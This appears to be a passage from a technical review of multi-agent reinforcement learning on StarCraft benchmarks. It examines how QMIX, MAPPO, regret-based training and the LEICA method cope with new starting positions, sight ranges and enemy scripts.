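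The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to agents that receive the current state, which changes throughout the episode. Those agents may have learned to retreat towards a particular place on the map, whereas plain QMIX agents learned to retreat from a nearby Zealot.

Sur and colleagues find a similar dependence when they switch off the units' GPS coordinates. On the scouting map, the COP team that trained with GPS wins 97% of episodes with it and 68% without it. A team that trained without GPS wins 94%. The observations and messages evidently provide enough information to manage without coordinates, but the first team had never trained without them.

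### Seeing further

The sight-range experiment on the scouting map also shows that more information does not always help. A longer sight range raised plain QMIX's win rate in training and in Test 2, but in Test 3 the win rate dipped at ranges of 15 to 25.

One possible reason is that the ground units learned to follow the scout. In training, the scout and the enemy always start together, so a unit that can see the scout from far away can use it to find the enemy. This still works in Test 2, where the two start together in a different place, but in Test 3 it would lead the units to the middle of the map. A unit with a short sight range rarely sees the scout from a distance, so it has less chance to learn to follow it.

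The explanation fits the dip but is only a guess. The team with the current state could learn the same shortcut, yet it does slightly better in Test 3 than in Test 2. The dip could also come from luck in a few training runs. Recording where the ground units gather in Test 3 would show whether they follow the scout.

On the kiting map, a longer sight range can make the task harder to learn. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX there with five seeds per sight range. The average win rate was 72% with a range of 9, 50% with 15 and 29% with 21. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points at a range of 15. This is evidence that extra information can slow learning, but they tested only from the usual starting configurations, so it doesn't show whether extra information makes a trained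 team more brittle. The central state also combined the agents' observations, so changing the sight range changed the mixing network's input.

In ordinary battles, distant information may hardly matter. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the sight range in SMACv2 from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03. They concluded that nearby units already provide most of the information an agent needs. To make the game a better test of hidden information, they had to remove enemy types and health from the observations.

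The form of the information also matters. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared plain QMIX on three SMACv2 maps with a version in which every agent sends its whole observation to all the others. Plain QMIX won 62%, 48% and 35% of episodes, while the version with full communication won 18%, 17% and 7%. QMIX with the full state did slightly better than plain QMIX, winning 65%, 56% and 40%. Sending whole observations therefore gave the agents more to process without giving them a usable picture, at least within the 3 million steps of training.

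### Building a picture without the initial state

Without a known start, agents have to cope with situations in which several states fit what they have seen. This is difficult for a method that learns by squared error, as the COP decoder does. Suppose that the enemy is equally likely to be in the south-west corner, at coordinate 0, or the north-east corner, at coordinate 1. The expected squared error of a guess x along each axis is

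½x² + ½(x − 1)²

which is lowest at x = ½. The best guess by this measure is the middle of the map, where the enemy never is.

Yang and colleagues address this problem with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible state remains. A second random input lets the model produce different states from the same observations, so it can place the enemy in either corner. They prove that if the possible states are far enough apart and the model is well trained, each estimate's expected error relative to one of those states is bounded. In the example, the model picks one corner, which at least gives the agents somewhere to search.

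Combined with MAPPO, the method beat the other ways of inferring the state on most of the altered SMAC and SMACv2 maps. Each experiment used three seeds. The teams trained and played from the same distribution of starting configurations, so the experiments didn't test whether the inferred states stay accurate when that distribution changes.

Bae and colleagues' protocol also works without a known initial state. A large language model writes code that decides what each agent should send. The researchers then measure how well each agent can reconstruct the state from its messages, and the language model revises the code. On the scouting map, the first version sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, so the ground units could not locate the enemy unless they knew where the scout was. The first revision added information about the scout's position, and the second added a fixed reference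 point and the identities of the units each agent could see. The final team won 96% of episodes from the usual starts, close to the win rate of QMIX with the full state.

The researchers also switched the starting positions on a map where three Banelings have to attack a Hydralisk almost simultaneously. The win rate went from 75.2% to 73.4%, a change well within the variation between the five training runs. This is encouraging, but the researchers say only that they designed the protocol on the original map, not whether they trained a new policy for the switched positions. If they did, the result shows that the messages remain useful there, but not that an already trained team can handle the new start.

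Training messages to describe the state can help with other kinds of shift. Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *TACTIC*, trained message networks to capture the full state from observations with randomly chosen sight ranges, then froze these networks and trained a policy at one sight range. In a SMACv2 battle with five units a side, a team trained at a fifth of the normal range won 41% of episodes when tested at five times the normal range, while all four comparison methods won less than 10%. Removing both the training term for reconstructing the state and the one for predicting how it changes clearly lowered performance. But the message networks were also trained on many sight ranges, so the benefit comes from some mixture of describing the state and varied training. The tests did not use held-out starting positions.

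Agents can also use a learned picture to detect unfamiliar situations. Jayalath and colleagues train a network to compress and reconstruct all the agents' observations, and treat an unusually large reconstruction error during play as a sign of something out of distribution. Agents can calculate this error without knowing the true state, because they already have the observations they are trying to reconstruct. The COP method could use its own observation error in the same way. A team that detects an unusual start this way would still need a policy for playing from it.

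## Do worst-case training and inferring the situation help?

Worst-case training is meant to prepare a team for unusual starts by making it practise the ones where it does worst. Context inference trains agents to work out which situation they are in during an episode. Both could help with new starting positions, but most experiments have tested them on other changes, such as noisy observations or new enemy behaviour.

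### Training for the worst start

Ordinary training maximises the average return under one initial-state distribution. Worst-case training takes a whole set U of distributions and maximises the return under the least favourable one:

max_π min_ρ J(π; ρ), with ρ in U

Suppose that U contains every possible distribution over some list of starts. J(π; ρ) is an average of the values V(s) of those starts, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The least favourable distribution therefore always picks the team's worst start, and the objective becomes

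max_π min_s V(s)

This works badly if the list includes a start that no team can win from. In this invented example, the numbers are win rates:

| Start | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| C (unwinnable) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% | |
| Largest regret | 65 points | 5 points | |

Policy 2 is clearly better, but both policies score zero in the worst case, so they are equal under the objective. Training that always picks the worst start would also run every episode from C. With the usual StarCraft reward, which counts damage, the team would learn to do as much damage as possible in a battle it can't win.

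A smaller set U doesn't remove the problem. For example, U could contain only distributions that use the ordinary training starts in a share 1 − δ of episodes and any starts at all in the rest. The worst case is then

(1 − δ) · J(π; ρ_train) + δ · min_s V(s)

If one start is unwinnable and only wins count, the second term is zero for every policy, which leaves the ordinary training objective multiplied by a constant.

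Multi-environment models generalise this objective. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) seeks a single policy that maximises the worst-case reward over a finite set of models, which can differ in their transitions, observations and rewards. Different starting positions fit this framework if each model begins with a dummy step that places the units. The paper's algorithms compute such policies for standard single-agent benchmarks, which are much smaller than a StarCraft battle.

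### Regret avoids unwinnable starts

Minimising the maximum regret avoids the problem with start C. As in the football search, even the best possible team loses from C, so the regret is zero. In the table, this rule selects Policy 2, which has the smaller maximum regret.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned this rule into a training method called PAIRED. It trains three networks together. The "adversary" builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls. The "protagonist" is the agent researchers want to train, and the "antagonist" is a second agent that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve. If faster solutions score higher, its reward is highest for the easiest mazes that only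 the antagonist can solve.

The researchers tested the trained agents in hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved 40% of attempts in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against a purely worst-case adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never solved either. This is good evidence for training on regret rather than on the plain worst case, but the tests used single agents, and the mazes had new walls as well as new starting positions.

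PAIRED's estimate of regret could also be too high in StarCraft, where luck affects the result. To reduce noise, the method compares the antagonist's best episode with the protagonist's average. If both agents have a 50% chance of winning from some start and each plays four episodes, the antagonist wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94. The estimated regret then averages 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

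Hidden information causes a more basic problem. If the enemy is out of sight in one of two corners and there is time to search only one, the team wins at most half the time, averaged over both corners. A team that knew where the enemy was would always win, so the regret is at least 50 percentage points for at least one corner, however long the team trains.

An adversary that maximises regret keeps presenting the cases where regret can't fall, so the agent stops improving on the others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this regret stagnation. In the example, any policy whose regret elsewhere stays below 50 points satisfies the objective, even if a little practice would remove that regret.

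Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and wins and losses have clearly separate rewards. On maps where the team has to search for the enemy, such a policy may not exist.

### Most robust methods guard against something else

In multi-agent research, "robust" rarely refers to starting positions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) prepares a team for worst-case actions by its own members. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) studies changes in the game's dynamics. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses mismatches between the training and deployment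 environments, including noise and attacks.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that policies that withstand one kind of disturbance may fail under another. It covers more than 82,000 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, and tests 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment.

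The study also separates robustness, which is performance during a disturbance, from resilience, which is recovery afterwards. It measures resilience by starting an episode in a state that a disturbance has produced and then letting it run normally. This has the same form as a placement test, J(π; ρ_test), with the disturbed states as the test starts. Some policies performed well under continual disturbance but failed when they started in an unusual state, often because few such states had appeared in training.

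Agents that cooperated better in training were also more resilient to mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances grew. Changing ordinary training settings raised resilience by 60% on average. Early stopping and a faster-learning critic helped consistently, while sharing one network among the agents could hurt. Researchers comparing methods on new initial configurations should therefore tune each method equally well, since one may otherwise do better only because of its settings.

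### Robust value factorisation

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case training to QMIX and similar methods. The modified methods learn the value of each joint action in the worst of a set of possible games close to the training game.

The difficulty is that each agent has to choose its own action. If every agent prepares for its own worst case, their choices may not fit together. Qu and colleagues show this with two agents, two actions each and two possible games:

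| Joint action | Value in game 1 | Value in game 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team should choose (1, 1) or (2, 2). But each pair's value is the sum of the agents' individual scores. When each agent takes the lower of its own two scores for each action, agent 1 prefers action 2 and agent 2 prefers action 1, so they play (2, 1), which has a worst case of only 0.6. The solution is to base all the individual scores on the game that is worst for the team as a whole.

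An uncertainty radius determines how different the possible games can be. The paper calls it ρ, but here it is δ, to avoid confusion with the initial-state distribution. In the simpler version, the game follows its normal rules with probability 1 − δ at each step and otherwise moves to the worst possible state, which is worth zero. The training target becomes

reward + γ(1 − δ) · (estimated value of the next step)

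This is the ordinary QMIX target with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.891, and a reward 20 steps ahead is weighted by 10% instead of 82%. Plain QMIX with the same reduced discount would therefore be a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

Qu and colleagues tested this version on the kiting map. They added random noise to the enemy positions that each agent perceived, with a standard deviation of 0.75 on the game's normalised scale. If positions are divided by the sight range of 9, as in standard SMAC observations, a typical error is almost 7 units. Across five training runs, teams trained with a small δ won significantly more often than ordinary teams. As δ increased, the benefit grew at first and then shrank. The researchers attribute the decline to excessive caution.

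This test gave agents false information about enemies that were in their usual positions, whereas a new start gives agents accurate information about unfamiliar positions. The two tests can even favour opposite policies, because a policy that replays memorised moves is unaffected by the noise but can fail from a new start.

The method also guarantees that the worst-case values are never higher than the true ones, provided the test game belongs to the set of possible games. A new placement doesn't change the game's rules, so the test game belongs to the set whatever the radius. But the guarantee assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, and it applies only to exact values, so a network's learned values may still be inaccurate for starts it never trained on.

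Robust training had mixed results on a building-heating task. The researchers trained teams on Tucson's climate and tested them on New York's in a different season. With VDN, which adds up the agents' values, robust training raised the score from 0.44 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is best. With QMIX, the score rose only from 0.48 to 0.52, a gain smaller than the standard error of either score.

### Inferring the situation

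Worst-case training produces one policy that has to cope with every situation. With context inference, the policy can change its behaviour once the agents have evidence about the situation. A recurrent network, the encoder, reads an agent's observations and actions so far and turns them into a short list of numbers called the context. Training teaches the encoder to produce contexts that help predict what happens next. The policy then receives the context as an additional input:

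π(a | history, context)

On the scouting map, for example, if the agents find two of the four corners empty, the probability that the enemy is in each remaining corner rises from 25% to 50%. A good context would carry this information, and the agents could head for one of those corners.

The encoder learns only from situations that occur in training. If the enemy has always started in a corner, nothing in training teaches the encoder to represent the possibility that the enemy is in the middle. The encoder also has few observations at the start of an episode, when an agent may already have to choose a direction.

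Kim and colleagues added context inference to MAPPO in their SMAX experiments. In the medium set of configurations, the win rate against unseen configurations rose from 19.7% to 27.0%, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points on each. In the large set, it rose only from 17.2% to 18.2%. The gains may be small because their ordinary MAPPO already has a recurrent network, which can infer something about the situation.

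### How LEICA works

Kim and colleagues argue that a team also has to learn how its own actions shape the enemy's response. Their method for this, LEICA (Learning Exogenous Influence for Coordination and Adaptation), builds on MAPPO and gives agents a bonus during training for actions that affect important parts of the state.

LEICA first splits the state into two parts. D contains the numbers that the team's actions change directly, and E contains those that mainly the enemy changes. In SMAX, a split made by hand looks like this:

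| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| D (direct) | friendly positions, friendly weapon cooldowns, enemy health |
| E (response) | enemy positions, enemy weapon cooldowns, friendly health |

The default version finds the split automatically. It trains a network to predict the next state, replaces one agent's action with another and measures how much each predicted number changes. The numbers that change most go into D. This takes the first 10% of training, and the split then stays fixed.

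Each agent i also infers two contexts from its history, z for the direct effects of actions and y for the enemy's behaviour. Two predictors use them:

next D ≈ f(S, aⁱ, zⁱ)

next E ≈ g(S, yⁱ)

Only the first predictor receives the agent's action. The team can still influence E, but with a delay. If a Stalker moves now, its new position may change where the Zealots go next.

To find out which parts of D matter, LEICA calculates two scores for each number in D:

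- **Influence:** how much the predicted enemy response changes when this number changes slightly, which is the size of the derivative ∂g/∂Dⱼ.
- **Value sensitivity:** how much the critic's estimate of future reward changes, which is the size of ∂V/∂Dⱼ.

After putting both scores on a common scale, LEICA combines them into

cⱼ = α · influenceⱼ + (1 − α) · sensitivityⱼ

A softmax then turns the scores into weights wⱼ. α starts at 1 and falls quickly, which shifts the emphasis from influence to value sensitivity as the critic becomes more reliable. After 10% of training, α has fallen to 0.37. The default version adds no bonus before then, so value sensitivity outweighs influence whenever it adds one.

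Finally, LEICA compares the predicted effect of the agent's action with the average effect of the actions it might have taken:

Δⱼ = | fⱼ(aⁱ) − Dⱼ | − E[ | fⱼ(a′) − Dⱼ | ], with a′ ~ πⁱ

bonus = Σⱼ wⱼ Δⱼ

The agent trains on the team's ordinary reward plus 0.03 times this bonus. The predictors and the bonus are needed only in training. During play, each agent uses its own history and the context encoder.

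### A worked example

Suppose that D contains only a Stalker's position and a Zealot's health. The position has more influence on the enemy's response, and the critic is more sensitive to the health. On the common scale, the position then scores +1 for influence and −1 for sensitivity, and the health scores −1 for influence and +1 for sensitivity.

With α = 0.8, the combined scores are 0.6 and −0.6. LEICA's softmax, which divides the scores by 0.5 first, gives weights of 0.92 for position and 0.08 for health. With α = 0.1, the weights are 0.04 and 0.96. (This leaves out the smoothing that LEICA applies between updates.)

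The Stalker can move, stop or attack. The probabilities and predicted changes are invented:

| Action | Probability | Change in position | Change in enemy health | Bonus at α = 0.8 | Bonus at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 50% | 0.10 | 0 | +0.045 | −0.008 |
| Stop | 30% | 0 | 0 | −0.047 | −0.012 |
| Attack | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.043 | +0.036 |

The average change in position is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the average change in health is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. At α = 0.8, the bonus for moving is therefore

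0.92 × (0.10 − 0.05) + 0.08 × (0 − 0.01) ≈ 0.045

The bonus favours moving at first and attacking later. Kim and colleagues saw a similar shift in a battle between three Stalkers and six Zealots, where the largest weights were first on the positions of friendly units and later on the health of enemy units.

The bonuses always average zero when weighted by the action probabilities, so an agent can't collect them just by causing a lot of change. The bonus also doesn't depend on direction. Moving towards the Zealots earns the same bonus as moving an equal distance away from them, and the Stalker has to learn from the ordinary reward which is better.

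### Results in SMAX

The tests cover five battles, with eight training runs per battle for each set. Each cell gives the average win rate on training configurations before the arrow and on unseen configurations after it. LAIES adds a different influence bonus to QMIX, and SHAQ divides the team's value among the agents using a rule from game theory. M3DDPG and M3PPO are worst-case methods.

| Method | Small set | Medium set | Large set |
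|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 → 66.5 | 53.7 → 19.7 | 53.5 → 17.2 |
| MAPPO with context | 83.3 → 75.2 | 56.4 → 27.0 | 53.6 → 18.2 |
| QMIX | 63.7 → 61.5 | 58.3 → 16.8 | 52.2 → 23.4 |
| LAIES | 44.7 → 40.9 | 59.8 → 9.8 | 57.2 → 14.0 |
| SHAQ | 2.5 → 1.8 | 22.0 → 15.0 | 33.3 → 24.6 |
| M3DDPG | 7.0 → 6.7 | 15.6 → 0.3 | 15.1 → 1.0 |
| M3PPO | 42.1 → 34.5 | 31.7 → 1.8 | 46.5 → 9.5 |
| LEICA, automatic split | 94.9 → 89.4 | 76.1 → 55.1 | 63.5 → 33.9 |
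| LEICA, split by hand | 92.2 → 84.0 | 76.0 → 56.5 | 69.7 → 45.9 |

LEICA has the highest win rates throughout. In the medium set, it wins 55.1% of episodes on unseen configurations, more than twice as many as any other method. It also wins more often on the training configurations, so part of its advantage comes from learning the task better in general. Its win rate drops less than MAPPO's on unseen configurations, but the drop is still large, at 21 points in the medium set and 30 in the large one.

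The evidence is strongest in the medium set, where LEICA's lead over MAPPO on unseen configurations is 35 points, with a 95% interval from 18 to 53. In the large set, its lead over SHAQ is 9 points, with an interval from −10 to 32. A randomly chosen LEICA run beats a randomly chosen SHAQ run in the same battle only 51% of the time. Kim and colleagues still report this lead as statistically significant, because their test treats the five battles as fixed. The interval also allows for variation between battles, so it better indicates what would happen in a new battle.

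They also removed or changed parts of LEICA in the medium set, beginning with the version split by hand:

| Version | Training configurations | Unseen configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| No split of the state | 69.3 | 43.6 |
| No bonus | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| Bonus without comparison to the average action | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Influence only (α = 1) | 67.6 | 40.2 |
| Value sensitivity only (α = 0) | 65.7 | 37.1 |
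| Constant α = 0.5 | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| α falls in a straight line | 71.5 | 49.6 |
| 10% of the split swapped at random | 65.4 | 39.1 |
| 30% swapped | 67.2 | 37.0 |
| 50% swapped | 55.6 | 22.7 |

Without the bonus, LEICA does about as well as MAPPO with context, so most of the improvement comes from the bonus. But when the researchers rewarded change in itself, by no longer subtracting the average effect, the team won less often than with no bonus. The split is useful but not essential, since LEICA without it still wins far more often than MAPPO.

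In another experiment, Kim and colleagues randomly replaced some of the team's actions during play. When 20% were replaced, LEICA won 12% of episodes against unseen configurations and MAPPO won 3%. When 40% were replaced, neither won any.

The researchers list several limitations of LEICA. It has to learn from training episodes which parts of the state respond to actions, and noise, hidden information or too little data could make this harder. The automatic split can't adapt if the game changes later. The main tests use only fixed enemy scripts, and the researchers studied only the SMAX benchmark in depth, although LEICA also beat MAPPO in a smaller test with simulated robots. The influence score measures effects only one step ahead, so it can miss delayed ones.

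### Would these gains carry over to new starting positions?

The SMAX results don't directly show whether LEICA helps with new starting distances, because the medium and large sets change the enemy scripts as well. In the small set, the starting distance stays the same, so LEICA's gain there is entirely against new scripts.

LEICA could help on some maps when units start in new places, because the enemy's rules stay the same and what a team has learned about drawing Zealots into a chase may still apply. But the bonus affects only training, and the team still practises only from the training starts. If the two sides start far apart, a friendly unit's movement may not affect the enemy for many steps, and the influence score can miss such delayed effects. On the scouting map, the enemy mostly stays where it is, so the team can hardly influence it.

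The low scores of M3DDPG and M3PPO are also weak evidence against worst-case training for new starts. Both methods trained against harmful changes to the agents' actions, but neither chose difficult starting positions. They also won less often than MAPPO on the training configurations, so they had learned the basic task less well. A worst-case method for new starts would have to vary the initial configuration and exclude or discount starts that no team can win from.
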